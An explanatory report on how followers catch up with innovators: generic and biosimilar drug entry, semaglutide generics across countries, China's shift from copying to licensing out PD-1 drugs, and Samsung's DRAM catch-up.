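Few imitators in other industries can take a market this fast. GE had to persuade hospitals to buy its CT scanners, whereas a generic maker starts with a government finding that its product is equivalent. State laws let pharmacists substitute the generic unless the doctor objects, and insurers charge patients less for it. The generic maker therefore needs hardly any sales force or reputation.

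Prices fall more slowly than the brand-name drug's market share, because the first generic challenger has little reason to discount deeply during its 180 days of exclusivity. According to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, prices fall by about 20 percent in markets with around three competitors. In markets with ten or more, prices are down 70 to 80 percent three years after the first generic arrives.

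The discount also depends on the product. The Center for Pharmacoeconomics' *We cannot detect if there is a market failure at 9 years* (2025) compares generic prices with the original drug's launch price. For four drugs that had faced generics for more than a year, the generic cost 87 to 99 percent less. For liraglutide, a diabetes drug that comes in an injector pen, the discount was between 2 and 45 percent, but its generics had been on sale for less than a year. The center belongs to an affiliate of an investment bank, and it picked famous launches instead of a random sample.

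### What it costs to make a copy

A biological drug, such as an antibody or a vaccine, comes from living organisms, and a close copy of one is called a biosimilar. In *Emerging Health Care Issues* (2009), the US Federal Trade Commission estimated the cost of developing generics and biosimilars. Kimball and colleagues quote two rival estimates of the cost of developing an original drug, $648 million and $2.7 billion.

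| Product | Development cost | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | $1–5 million | 3–5 years |
| Biosimilar | $100–200 million | 8–10 years |
| Original drug | $648 million–2.7 billion | 10–15 years |

On these figures, a generic costs less than 1 percent as much to develop as an original drug, and a biosimilar costs between 4 and 31 percent as much. In Mansfield's study, imitators spent an average of 65 percent as much as the innovator. The percentages are rough because the estimates come from different years. Estimates for original drugs also depend heavily on how many failed drugs are included in the cost of each successful one, while a generic firm rarely has to worry that the molecule won't work.

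Generics are cheap partly because the law lets their makers rely on another company's trials, though the same statute also delays generics for years. Without the abbreviated application, the chemistry would be just as easy, but a generic firm would have to pay to repeat much of the clinical work.

Biosimilars remain expensive even with an abbreviated approval route. A chemist can make a small molecule identical to the original, but living cells produce a mixture of slightly different versions of a protein. The mixture depends on the cell line, nutrients, temperature and purification steps, and the original firm keeps most of those details secret. A follower can buy and analyse the drug, but must then develop its own cells and process to make a close enough match. Teece's petrochemical customer would have much the same difficulty with the catalyst.

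The follower must also convince the regulator that the remaining differences don't matter. This has often meant a comparative efficacy trial, in which patients receive either the biosimilar or the original. In an October 2025 draft guidance, the FDA proposed to stop asking for most of these trials when laboratory comparisons and a study of blood levels provide enough evidence. The agency estimated that such a trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average.

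The trial costs roughly an eighth to a quarter of the Federal Trade Commission's estimate for developing a biosimilar. Dropping it would be a real saving, but most of the cost would remain, including that of developing the manufacturing process. Draft guidance does not bind the FDA or the companies, and even a final version would not change a biological drug's exclusivity, which is set by statute. The FDA cannot accept a biosimilar application until four years after it approves the original drug, and cannot approve one until twelve years after.

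The length of the twelve-year period is disputed. In the study that the industry association paid for, Grabowski calculated that a portfolio of biological drugs takes 12.9 years to break even. Kimball and colleagues argue that the period should be shorter because new technology has made drug development cheaper. Jonathan Kimball works for the generic makers' trade association, so both sides have a stake in the outcome.

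Waits for biosimilars have been longer than twelve years. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* gives a median of 21.5 years, though for only four drugs. These waits were partly due to the law, not just the difficulty of copying drugs made in living cells. A drug with that much exclusivity must have launched in the 1990s, and the United States had no abbreviated route for biosimilars until Congress created one in 2010. More recent cases are closer to the figure for small molecules. The Center for Pharmacoeconomics found that the biological drugs Prolia and Stelara each had slightly more than fourteen years without a competitor.

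### Semaglutide: one molecule under different laws

Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy, was close to a natural experiment in 2026 because its legal protection ended in some countries but not others, while the molecule and the know-how for making it were the same everywhere. Semaglutide is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and is harder to produce than most tablets. The FDA approved Ozempic in 2017.

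| Country | Legal protection | Generics |
|---|---|---|
| India | Ended in March 2026 | On sale by late April 2026 |
| Canada | Ended in January 2026 | First approval in late April 2026 |
| Brazil | Ended in March 2026 | Launching by early August 2026 |
| China | Ended in March 2026 | Under review in late April 2026 |
| United States | Still in force | Not expected before the early 2030s |

Canada is the most informative case because Novo Nordisk lost its patent protection for semaglutide there by mistake, rather than because the government chose to protect the drug less. The company made an error in paying a small fee to maintain the patent, according to BioSpace's *Generic of Novo's GLP-1 arrives in Canada*. Most comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because a government with weak patents may also differ in other ways that affect generics.

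By January, the regulator, Health Canada, had received nine applications for generic semaglutide, including ones from Sandoz, Teva, Apotex and Aspen, according to Business Day's *Aspen Pharmacare eyes Canada's market for generic weight loss jabs* (2026). None of the generics was ready for sale then. Dr. Reddy's and Sandoz both needed extra time to supply information, and Dr. Reddy's won the first approval in late April. Apotex received the third approval on June 29, for the first Canadian generic aimed at weight loss, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Canada approves first generic semaglutide injection for weight loss* (2026). Aspen had received approval by July 20, as BNN Bloomberg's *Aspen Pharmacare wins Canada approval for generic Ozempic after Novo patent expiry* (2026) reported.

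Brazil's regulator had approved no generic semaglutide by late April, more than a month after the patent expired. Firms were launching generics there too by early August, according to *오젬픽 독점 끝났다···세마글루타이드 제네릭 경쟁 본격화* (현, 2026) in the Korean outlet Newsway.

Americans will probably wait at least five years longer than Canadians for generic Ozempic. DT Next's *Ozempic goes generic for billions of people* attributes the later date in the United States and Europe to rules that extend the original firm's monopoly. The American date is roughly in line with the fourteen-year ceiling, which runs from the drug's 2017 approval to 2031. Other patents could delay generics further. The New York Sun's *Coming Generic Versions of GLP-1 Drugs Expected To Boost Global Use* cites an estimate by the consultancy Markman Advisors that generic Wegovy may not reach the United States until close to 2040.

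Regulation may affect what generics cost as well as when they arrive. Novo Nordisk's product cost about $400 a month in Canada, where pricing rules could require a generic discount of up to 75 percent. In countries with many competitors, analysts expect the price of some versions to fall to about $15 a month.

The differences of a few months between India, Canada and Brazil are weak evidence about the effect of patents, because the countries differ in wealth, demand and how quickly their regulators work. Generic firms also knew years ahead when protection would end. If it had ended without warning in 2018, they would have needed time to develop a manufacturing process, and the first copies might not have arrived until the early 2020s.

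Firms could therefore copy semaglutide within about eight years of its first approval, though the case doesn't show how long the copying itself takes. It does isolate the effect of law on the rest of the lag, because nobody has to discover anything between the first Canadian generic and the first American one. If the American patents ended tomorrow, firms with approved products elsewhere would still need FDA approval, and Canada's experience suggests that such a review can delay even well-prepared applicants for months.

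## How did Chinese drug firms move from copying to licensing out?

Until the mid-2010s, Chinese drug firms mainly made generics. By 2026 they accounted for more than half the value of the world's drug licensing deals, at least on paper. The shift is easiest to follow in one group of cancer drugs, the PD-1 inhibitors.

PD-1 is a receptor on T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells. When a protein called PD-L1 binds to it, the T cell becomes less active. Many tumours carry PD-L1 and so escape attack. A PD-1 inhibitor is an antibody that covers the receptor and blocks PD-L1 from binding, so the T cell stays active. Some drugs cover PD-L1 instead, with much the same effect, and counts of PD-1 inhibitors often include them.

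Each Chinese firm developed its own antibody against the same target as the American drugs and ran its own clinical trials, so the products were follow-on drugs rather than biosimilars.

### Four years or six months

The FDA approved the first two PD-1 inhibitors on the American market, Merck's Keytruda and Bristol-Myers Squibb's Opdivo, in 2014. Neither reached China until 2018, and domestic rivals followed almost at once. The dates below come from Oncology Pipeline's *China's 20th PD-(L)1 drug*.

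| PD-1 inhibitor | Company | Approved in China |
|---|---|---|
| Opdivo | Bristol-Myers Squibb | June 15, 2018 |
| Keytruda | Merck | July 26, 2018 |
| Toripalimab | Junshi | December 17, 2018 |
| Sintilimab | Innovent | December 24, 2018 |
| Camrelizumab | Hengrui | May 31, 2019 |
| Tislelizumab | BeiGene | December 28, 2019 |
| Penpulimab | Akeso | August 5, 2021 |

The first Chinese rival to Opdivo and Keytruda came about four years after their American approvals, but six months after Opdivo's approval in China and less than five months after Keytruda's.

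The shorter figure mostly reflects how late the originals arrived in China, and neither figure measures how long Junshi spent on development. Like most American follow-on drugs of recent decades, the Chinese ones came out of a race that began before the first drug was on sale. But the competitors faced different risks, because a firm still in early development in 2014 already knew that the target worked, while Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb had to find that out for themselves.

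Matching here means having an approved drug, which is a fairly low standard. *Toripalimab*, a review of the drug's trials, found effects comparable to those of Keytruda and Opdivo in several types of tumour, but most of the trials were mid-stage, all the patients were Chinese, and no trial compared toripalimab directly with either drug.

Follow-on drugs kept entering the Chinese market. The price survey *Availability and Affordability of Oncology Drugs in 2012-2021* lists eleven PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs in China and seven in the United States. Seven of the eleven in China were domestic. China later approved a twentieth, giving the class more drugs than any in DiMasi and Paquette's American sample.

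### What happened to the price

Foreign firms cut their prices before any Chinese rival was on sale. Opdivo entered China at about half its American price, which still came to 36,884 yuan a month for a 60-kilogram patient. The average disposable income was 25,974 yuan a year, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Drugmaker to Halve Price of Cutting-Edge Cancer Drug in China* (2018). Merck also halved the price of Keytruda. Junshi then said it would charge about a third as much as Merck, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Biotech Firm Aims to Beat Foreign Rivals on Price* (2019).

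Prices fell much further when the makers negotiated with China's national insurance system. The table gives the cost of a year's treatment at list price, from the survey, and the cost after each drug's first successful negotiation. The post-negotiation costs are calculated from the survey's doses, using negotiated prices from *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Pembrolizumab Plus Pemetrexed and Platinum Versus Chemotherapy Alone* and, for sintilimab, the 64 percent cut reported by the lung cancer news site ILCN.

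| Drug | Annual cost at list price | After first negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Keytruda, United States | $173,000 | – |
| Keytruda, China | $96,000 | Not covered |
| Opdivo, China | $76,000 | Not covered |
| Tislelizumab | $57,000 | $11,500 |
| Camrelizumab | $53,000 | $7,700 |
| Sintilimab | $42,000 | $15,000 |
| Toripalimab | $29,000 | $8,400 |

At these prices, a year of Keytruda in the United States cost about twenty times as much as a year of toripalimab in China. List prices overstate what some patients paid, because Merck gave free doses to patients who had done well on three months of paid treatment. Prices also continued to fall. *Comparative cost-effectiveness of first-line pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy vs. chemotherapy alone* reports a later price of $148 per 100 mg for sintilimab, down from $1,233 in the survey.

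Competition had this effect because China had one dominant buyer that, with many similar drugs to choose from, could refuse any of them. In the United States, the class had seven drugs by 2021, but Keytruda's list price still rose from $4,513 to $5,669 per 100 mg, according to Oncology Pipeline.

Merck stayed out of the national insurance scheme to protect its prices elsewhere. *Evaluation of changes in price, volume and expenditure of PD-1 drugs* reports that all four PD-1 drugs on the scheme's list by 2022 were Chinese. Chinese firms therefore had the insured market to themselves, even though their drugs had reached China after Merck's.

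### A queue of 18,597 applications

In 2015, China began to reform how it approved drugs and clinical trials. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the regulator received 8,868 applications in 2014 and completed 5,261, which left a backlog of 18,597. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken three and a half years even with no new applications. In the United States, a firm may start a trial if the FDA hasn't objected within 30 days.

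The regulator raised its fees and used the money to hire more reviewers, going from about 70 when the reform began to about 800 by 2018. It also reviewed important drugs ahead of generics, published its criteria and increased the penalties for falsified data. The target for deciding on a trial application became 60 working days.

Jia and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing 109 categories of drugs. Waits generally fell further in categories where the backlog had been worst. An additional cut of 227 days was associated with a 68 percent increase in trial approvals in 2018–21. There was no such relationship before the reform. Existing firms and new firms each accounted for half of the increase.

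Jia and colleagues also checked whether the drugs were more original, meaning that they acted on targets American or European developers had not already used. They found no change within a category, but the industry as a whole became more original because the new firms were more likely to try new targets.

Some of the increase in approvals may be temporary, because a faster agency approves more trials while it clears its backlog, and the categories with the largest cuts had the largest backlogs. Starting the count in 2018 reduces this problem but may not remove it. Still, the approvals led to more actual trials in all three phases, so the effect wasn't limited to approvals.

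### A market for new drugs

Even if trials had been approved quickly, Chinese firms would have lacked a reason to run them, because national insurance covered mainly generics. Most patients had to pay for new drugs themselves, and few could afford one like Opdivo. In 2016 the government started to offer coverage in exchange for a lower price, though a quarter of the negotiations failed. *A Double Dose of Reform* (Barwick, Swanson and Xia, 2026) estimates that the policy reduced retail prices by 48 percent and patients' own costs by 80 percent, and raised use by 350 percent.

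The extra volume more than made up for the lower price. If a drug's price halves and its volume rises 4.5-fold, revenue more than doubles. An antibody costs little to produce once the factory exists, so much of the added revenue is profit.

Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, argue that this larger market was the main cause of China's rise in drug development. In 2010, China had less than 8 percent of the world's clinical trials. By 2020 it was registering more trials than the United States, and domestic firms accounted for 88 percent of the growth in company trials after 2015. Barwick and colleagues combined databases of trials, drug approvals, licensing deals, sales, scientific publications and government policies, and compared 332 disease categories to see whether trials increased most where insurance had added the most drugs.

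Lung, liver and kidney cancer had some of the largest gains in insurance coverage and some of the sharpest increases in clinical trials. Barwick and colleagues found no increase in trials after 2015 in categories where insurance added no coverage. China's trial numbers also diverged from the American trend in 2016–17, whereas publications and the number of US-trained scientists returning to China had been growing steadily for years.

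*China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, divides the growth in trials for cancer, the largest field, among possible causes. China had 1,004 more cancer trials in 2024 than in 2016, and the insurance reform accounts for 439 of them, or about 43 percent. Scientific knowledge and returning talent together account for 24 percent. Three other policies, including the 2015 approval reform and the industrial subsidies of Made in China 2025, account for less than 1 percent in total. About a third of the growth is unexplained.

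The economist Florian Ederer praised the paper at a conference but raised several problems (Ederer 2026, *Discussion of “From Free Rider to Innovator”*). The insurance reform coincided with other reforms. The split assumes that the effects of the different causes simply add up, and it has no uncertainty ranges. Some of the evidence that the trials became more novel depends on incomplete data about how drugs work and on a language model's classifications.

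The assumption that effects add up is especially doubtful here, because a bigger market can't produce trials that the regulator won't approve, and quick approval is of little use to a firm without customers. If both were necessary, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. The split also starts from 2016, a year after the approval reform began.

The effect of insurance coverage is also hard to separate from that of scientific progress, because insurers can only cover drugs that exist. Lung cancer gained coverage partly because PD-1 inhibitors and other new treatments worked for it, and the same progress would have attracted more trials anyway. Comparisons with categories that gained no coverage don't resolve this, since many of them may not have had comparable progress. It would help to compare diseases that had similar trends before the reform but different exposure to it,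 as Ederer suggests.

The timing of the PD-1 drugs shows that the insurance reform can't be the whole explanation. Junshi and Innovent won approval about two years after the reform began, so their antibodies must have been in development before it. The firms therefore had the necessary scientists and know-how before the insured market existed. Faster approvals probably helped these first firms more than the insurance reform did. The reform better explains the many firms that followed, and why Chinese firms could afford to keep going after the price collapsed.

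### Getting into the United States

In 2019, Richard Pazdur, then a senior cancer regulator at the FDA, invited Chinese firms to bring their PD-1 drugs to the United States if they would sell them for less, ILCN reports. Eli Lilly, Innovent's American partner, promised a 40 percent discount on sintilimab, according to the market research firm DelveInsight.

In 2022, the FDA refused to approve it. The main trials had taken place only in China, and the agency was concerned that the results might not apply to American patients, according to Vokinger, Li and Wouters in *The Rise of Drug Innovation in China*. The FDA accepts applications that rely entirely on foreign trials only if it considers the data relevant to the American population and medical practice. This requirement was a serious hurdle for a PD-1 drug in 2022, because American doctors already had several such drugs.

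The FDA did approve other Chinese PD-1 inhibitors, at first for small groups of patients. It approved toripalimab in 2023 for nasopharyngeal cancer, which is rare in the United States, and tislelizumab in 2024 for some patients with oesophageal cancer. Toripalimab's American seller set the list price only 20 percent below Keytruda's.

American approval therefore gives a third way to count the lag. Toripalimab followed Keytruda by about four years counting to its Chinese approval, and by about nine counting to its American approval. To enter the American market, Junshi needed evidence that the FDA would accept and a partner to file the application and sell the drug, but it didn't need a new molecule.

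The wait between Chinese and American approval varies. China approved fruquintinib, a drug for colorectal cancer, in 2018, and the FDA followed in 2023. But efbemalenograstim alfa, which treats a side effect of chemotherapy, went from Chinese to American approval in six months during 2023. In City News Service's *A Headline Drug Deal Is Only the Tip* (2026), Felix Fei of the consultancy EY says that drugs are easier to take abroad when their makers design trials for foreign regulators from the start.

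### Ivonescimab

Few Chinese firms have the money or staff to run trials on several continents and then sell to American hospitals. Most rely on out-licensing, selling another company the right to develop and market a drug, usually outside the seller's home market. In Teece's terms, the buyer supplies the complementary assets needed to bring the seller's invention to market.

The best-known example is ivonescimab, an antibody from the Chinese firm Akeso. It blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. In December 2022, the American company Summit Therapeutics agreed to pay $500 million upfront for the rights in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. It promised up to $4.5 billion more if the drug met regulatory and sales targets, according to City News Service's *US Setback Fails to Derail Akeso's Global Ambitions for Cancer Drug*.

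China approved ivonescimab in May 2024. In a Chinese trial called HARMONi-2, the drug then kept lung cancer from progressing for longer than Keytruda did. Summit Therapeutics (2026) reported that patients in the trial also lived longer on ivonescimab than on Keytruda.

Summit built its American application on another trial, HARMONi, in patients whose lung cancer had a particular mutation. Akeso had nearly finished enrolling a Chinese trial for the same condition, so the companies moved its eligible patients into HARMONi and added Western ones. Akeso's chief executive called this "a bit of a shortcut", according to BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny*. It saved time, but by the main analysis, the researchers had followed the Asian patients for a median of 32.7 months and the Western patients for only 9.2.

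| HARMONi result | Ivonescimab plus chemotherapy | Placebo plus chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died | 6.8 months | 4.4 months |
| Median survival | 16.8 months | 14.0 months |

The delay in progression was statistically significant, but the survival benefit was not, with a p-value of 0.057 when the trial's design required less than 0.0448. At that point, the estimated risk of death for Western patients was only 2 percent lower with ivonescimab than without it. With longer follow-up, the estimated reduction grew to 24 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 48 percent reduction to a 10 percent increase.

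The FDA refused the application in November 2026. It said the delay in progression was too modest to justify the added risks without a proven survival benefit. It also said that 93 percent of the progressions and deaths in the analysis occurred in patients enrolled in China, which left too few elsewhere to judge whether the drug helped Americans. The FDA had warned about this in March 2023 and May 2025, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety*. The agency recommended a new trial in several regions.

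About 38 percent of the patients were Western, but only 18 of the 275 progressions and deaths occurred outside China, because the Western patients had joined too recently for many to have progressed or died. Although the shortcut had made the trial international, the data that mattered still came almost entirely from China.

The refusal applied only to the drug's use in one small group of patients. Summit has several international trials under way, including HARMONi-3, which compares ivonescimab plus chemotherapy with Keytruda plus chemotherapy. Six weeks before the decision, AstraZeneca completed a $2 billion investment in Summit.

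With ivonescimab, Western companies also became the ones following a Chinese drug. Bristol Myers Squibb, BioNTech, Pfizer, Merck and AbbVie are all developing drugs of the same type, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Summit rejection puts PD-1xVEGF class on notice to establish overall survival*, and Akeso already sells one in China. Much of this work began with purchases. Ivonescimab's success in China prompted a series of deals for similar Chinese drugs, according to NDTV Profit's *US FDA Rejects Summit's China-Originated Lung Cancer Drug*. A Western company can shorten its lag by buying a rival's project, but even if the drug has been tested in China, the company may still need time for trials elsewhere.

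### Headline values and cash

China's share of drug licensing has grown very quickly on every available count, although the counts cover different sets of deals.

| Year | China's share of potential deal value | Deals counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 8% | US and European partnerships |
| 2021 | 10% | All licensing deals |
| 2025 | 34% | US and European partnerships |
| 2026, first nine months | 58% | All licensing deals |

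The 2020 and 2025 figures come from EY. The 2021 figure comes from BioSpace's *Summit’s PD-1xVEGF rejected by FDA in lung cancer*, and the 2026 figure comes from the investment bank Locust Walk, as reported in BioSpace's *China’s licensing deals soar as US biotechs enjoy a bumper M&A year* (2026). Because the sources count differently, the last two rows do not show growth from 34 to 58 percent in a single year.

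The deal values are also mostly conditional. A licensing deal usually combines a payment at signing with milestone payments, which the buyer owes only if the drug passes trials, wins approval or reaches sales targets. Locust Walk's chief executive told BioSpace that most sellers never receive all of their milestone payments.

| Seller and buyer | Paid upfront | Possible milestones | Upfront share |
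|---|---|---|---|
| Akeso and Summit, 2022 | $500 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Innovent and Pfizer, 2026 | $650 million | $9.85 billion | 6% |
| Hansoh and Bayer, 2026 | $150 million | $3.1 billion | 5% |

City News Service's *China's Biotech Licensing Boom Has a Value Problem* (2026) gives the terms for Innovent, and Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026) gives those for Hansoh. In the first half of 2026, Chinese firms signed 81 foreign licensing deals potentially worth about $110 billion. An industry count puts the disclosed upfront payments at about $5 billion, less than 5 percent of the potential value.

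China's regulator had counted a higher total by mid-September, with more than $120 billion in potential value and more than $10 billion upfront, according to Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026). Upfront payments are unlikely to have doubled in ten weeks while the total value rose by about a tenth, so the two counts probably include different payments. In both counts, more than 90 percent of the money depends on later events.

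Chinese firms receive a smaller share of a deal's potential value upfront than American firms do, but their deals are larger, so they receive more cash upfront on average. Locust Walk put the upfront share at 6 percent for Chinese sellers and 10 percent for American ones in 2026, but the average Chinese deal had a potential value of $2.2 billion, compared with $1 billion for an American one. That works out at roughly $130 million upfront for the Chinese seller and $100 million for the American. The stage of development also affects the upfront share. BioPharma Dive (2026) reported from PitchBook data that nearly three quarters of the cross-border deals in 2025 involved drugs still in laboratory work or the first phase of human trials. Most drugs at that stage will fail.

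Upfront payments are a better measure of the trend, and they have grown too. Total upfront payments to Chinese firms rose from $1.1 billion in 2022 to $5.6 billion in 2025, and the number of deals rose from 42 to 93, according to data from the research firm Evaluate in Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026).

Licensing figures also exaggerate how far the United States has fallen behind, because successful American biotech companies often sell themselves instead of licensing out their drugs. Of the $173 billion that buyers spent on biotech acquisitions in the first nine months of 2026, 91 percent went to American companies and 1 percent to Chinese ones. Chinese firms have fewer chances to sell themselves or raise venture capital, and many use licensing to fund their next drug.

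### How original are the new drugs?

A firm can sell a promising drug without discovering anything about how to treat the disease. A July 2026 study in *Health Affairs* by Grace Collins, Divita Pandita and colleagues compared the cancer drugs that American and Chinese regulators approved between 2020 and 2025. *China outpaces the US in cancer approvals, lags behind on first approvals* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the main results.

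| Cancer drugs, 2020–25 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 87 | 94 |
| First in class worldwide | 30 | 6 |
| Of those, later approved by the other country | 13 | 0 |

China approved more drugs, but the United States approved five times as many that were the first of their kind anywhere. The comparison is by regulator, so a Chinese drug first approved by the FDA would count for the United States. Firms of any nationality tend to file there first because it is the largest market. But the difference is too large for filing order alone to explain, particularly as the FDA has approved none of the six first-of-their-kind drugs that China approved.

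China does better on other measures, but they are easier to meet. The number of drugs that China approved before any other country rose from 9 in 2018 to 45 in 2024, and Chinese manufacturers developed 40 of those 45, according to Vokinger and colleagues. But a new drug can still act on a target that other firms have used for years. Ivonescimab is a borderline case because it was the first marketed drug to block both PD-1 and VEGF, but doctors already had drugs that blocked each of them separately.

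Approvals also reflect decisions firms made about a decade earlier, when the reforms had barely begun. The development pipeline reflects more recent decisions. A *JAMA* study covered in Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* found that China was the country of origin for 8 percent of the world's drug programmes in 2015 and 32.3 percent in 2024, while the American share fell from 48.2 to 37.4 percent. Most of the Chinese programmes are at an early stage, so it will be years before anyone knows how many first-in-class drugs they produce. Fei judges that the United States still leads in basic research and in finding new targets, while China is faster and cheaper at turning known or emerging science into drugs that are ready for trials.

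## How did Korean firms catch up in memory chips?

DRAM is the standard working memory of computers. For decades, manufacturers named each generation by its capacity, so a 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits and a 1M chip about a million. When Samsung decided to make DRAM in 1983, American and Japanese firms dominated the market, and Korean factories mostly assembled chips for foreign companies. By 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

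Samsung's lag in producing its first working DRAM chips shrank from roughly four years at the 64K generation to two years at 256K, one year at 1M and six months at 4M, and by the 256M generation it was ahead. Accounts of the catch-up usually cite these figures, but Samsung's lag in selling chips followed a different path, and many other DRAM makers failed.

### Samsung's lag at each generation

The figures trace back to work published in 1997 by Linsu Kim, a professor at Korea University. *A study on the process model of knowledge absorptive capacity* (Ali and Park, 2012) reproduces his table, which compares "development" dates in Korea with those in the United States and Japan. The table doesn't define development, but its early Korean dates match the years in which Samsung first produced a working chip. A working chip shows that a firm's design and process can work, but the firm may still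 need more than a year to make the chip in volume.

*Innovation and Technological Learning in Korea* (Dongyoub Shin, 1998) gives separate dates for working chips and for sales. The market date for the 16M chip comes from *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Jang-Sup Shin, 2015) and refers to mass production.

| Generation | Samsung's first working chip | Lag (Linsu Kim) | Samsung on the market | Lag |
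|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | November 1983 | 4 years | Early 1984 | 40 months behind the US, 18 behind Japan |
| 256K | October 1984 | 2 years | Early 1986 | 18 months |
| 1M | July 1986 | 1 year | Late 1987 | 12 months |
| 4M | Early 1988 | 6 months | – | – |
| 16M | Mid-1990 | 3 months | 1991 | First |
| 64M | Late 1992 | None | 1994 | First |
| 256M | August 1994 | Ahead | – | – |

All of these are backward-looking gaps. Against Japanese firms, the lag in sales fell from 18 months at 64K to 12 months at 1M, a much smaller drop than in the lag for working chips, which fell from four years to one. At 16M, which firm came first depends on the measure. Toshiba had a sample slightly before Samsung, and its sample was much faster, but Samsung mass-produced the chip first.

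Estimates of the lag differ most for the 256K chip. FAB's *From Tokyo to the memory crown*, a web history that cites no sources for its figures, puts it at about three years instead of two. Rounding could explain the difference. Linsu Kim gives only the year, 1982, for the leaders' chip, and Samsung's came in October 1984, so the gap was between 22 and 33 months.

The disagreement about the 4M chip is harder to resolve. ETRI, the government institute that managed a joint Korean programme for the chip, dates the programme's success to February 1989 and puts the lag at a year (*Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower*). Linsu Kim says Korea produced the chip in early 1988, six months behind the leaders. ETRI also reports that American and Japanese firms had 4M prototypes by 1985. If the lag is measured from those early prototypes, Korea was more than two years behind.

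Some accounts also mistakenly date production from the first working chip. Asia Economy reports that Samsung started producing 1-megabit chips in July 1986, but that is when its engineers got the first one to work. According to Dongyoub Shin, Samsung didn't sell any until late 1987.

### How Samsung closed the gap

Samsung began with a 64K memory design licensed from Micron Technology, a small American firm in financial trouble that also trained Samsung's engineers. Samsung had looked for such firms after Texas Instruments, Motorola and NEC all refused to license their 64K technology. It also licensed technology for other kinds of memory from the Japanese firm Sharp (S. Ran Kim, 1996, *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*).

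A team in Seoul then took six months to produce a working 64K chip from a design that Samsung had licensed from Micron. A follower without a willing licensor would have needed longer.

Samsung also hired people with know-how that the licence didn't supply. Its Silicon Valley team had five Korean-American scientists with chip design experience and 300 American engineers, whom it paid more than the local average. Two more Korean-American scientists joined the team in Seoul. Han, in *[Chip Talk] The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*, describes later recruits, including Chin Dae-je, who left IBM in 1985 and worked on the 16M chip. This case fits well with Agarwal and Gort's explanation that lags shrank because skilled workers changed employers more often.

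From 1984, Samsung made its teams in Seoul and Silicon Valley compete. For the 256K chip, the Seoul team licensed another Micron design, developed its own manufacturing process, and had a working chip after eight months. The Silicon Valley team had no licence, so it took competitors' chips apart to see how they worked, and in July 1985 it produced a better chip than Seoul's. Samsung learned to design a chip from this second project, and for the 1M chip it turned down a licence and developed its own design.

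Korea didn't honour foreign product patents until 1986, which made this kind of copying easier. Linsu Kim's *The multifaceted evolution of Korean technological capabilities* (2004) argues that strong patents hinder countries at an early stage of industrialisation, when firms learn by imitating mature products. Weak patents at home were of limited help with DRAM, however, because Korea exported about 90 percent of its chips and foreign patents still applied in the countries that bought them.

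Samsung also saved time by working in parallel. It built its first DRAM factory in six months, compared with the usual two to three years, according to Moon, in *[Chip Talk] Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. The IMD business-school case *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. (B)* puts the construction time at less than a year. For the 1M chip, Samsung built the production line while its engineers were still developing the product, which risked leaving it with an expensive, idle factory if they failed.

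### Did the government programme matter?

The Korean government is often credited with the catch-up. In October 1986 it launched a joint project with Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai to develop the 4M chip, and it paid 57 percent of the cost. ETRI describes a tightly run programme in which each firm had its own targets, evaluators scored every step, and the director held a meeting each morning.

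According to Dongyoub Shin, however, the companies' researchers were unwilling to work together, the consortium dissolved, and each firm developed the chip separately. ETRI has an obvious interest in its own version, but the two accounts may partly describe the same arrangement, because ETRI also says it let each company do its own research and compete.

The programme cannot explain Samsung's early catch-up, because Samsung's lag in working chips had already fallen from four years to one by July 1986, three months before the programme began. It may still have helped with later generations, especially at Goldstar and Hyundai, which were further behind.

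The government had been sceptical at first. The Korea Development Institute, a public research body, told the government in a confidential report that to have a chip industry, a country needed more than 100 million people, an income above $10,000 per head and a domestic market for half the industry's output. Korea met none of these conditions. The forecast was wrong partly because it assumed a chip maker needs customers at home, when memory chips can be sold anywhere.

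### Why DRAM suited a follower

Samsung considered several products before choosing DRAM. It ruled out processors and custom chips because they were hard to design. DRAM was comparatively simple, and the most important skill was manufacturing it cheaply with few defects. DRAM was also a standard product that computer makers could buy from several suppliers, so a newcomer could win orders on price and quality without persuading anyone to redesign a product.

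Leadership in memory chips moved from the United States to Japan around 1980 and then to Korea in the 1990s. Microprocessors rely on much of the same science and equipment, but Intel, which invented them in 1971, was still the leading maker more than four decades later. A rival processor had to run the software customers already owned, which was written for Intel's chips. The comparison is imperfect because processors are also harder to design, but it supports the view that a standard product makes imitation easier.

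DRAM also gave followers a predictable target. Capacity quadrupled about every three years, so a firm in 1983 could be fairly confident that customers would want a 1M chip a few years later. Japanese firms had learned to use this predictability in the 1970s. Each time they nearly matched an American chip, the Americans moved on to the next size, first from 1K to 4K and then from 4K to 16K. The Japanese firms then developed 16K and 64K together, and reached 64K in 1979 at almost the same time as the Americans.

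Samsung later did the same with 4M and 16M chips. Jang-Sup Shin calls this a "dynamic catch-up strategy". It works only if the follower knows what the next generation will be and can afford to develop it before the current one has earned any money.

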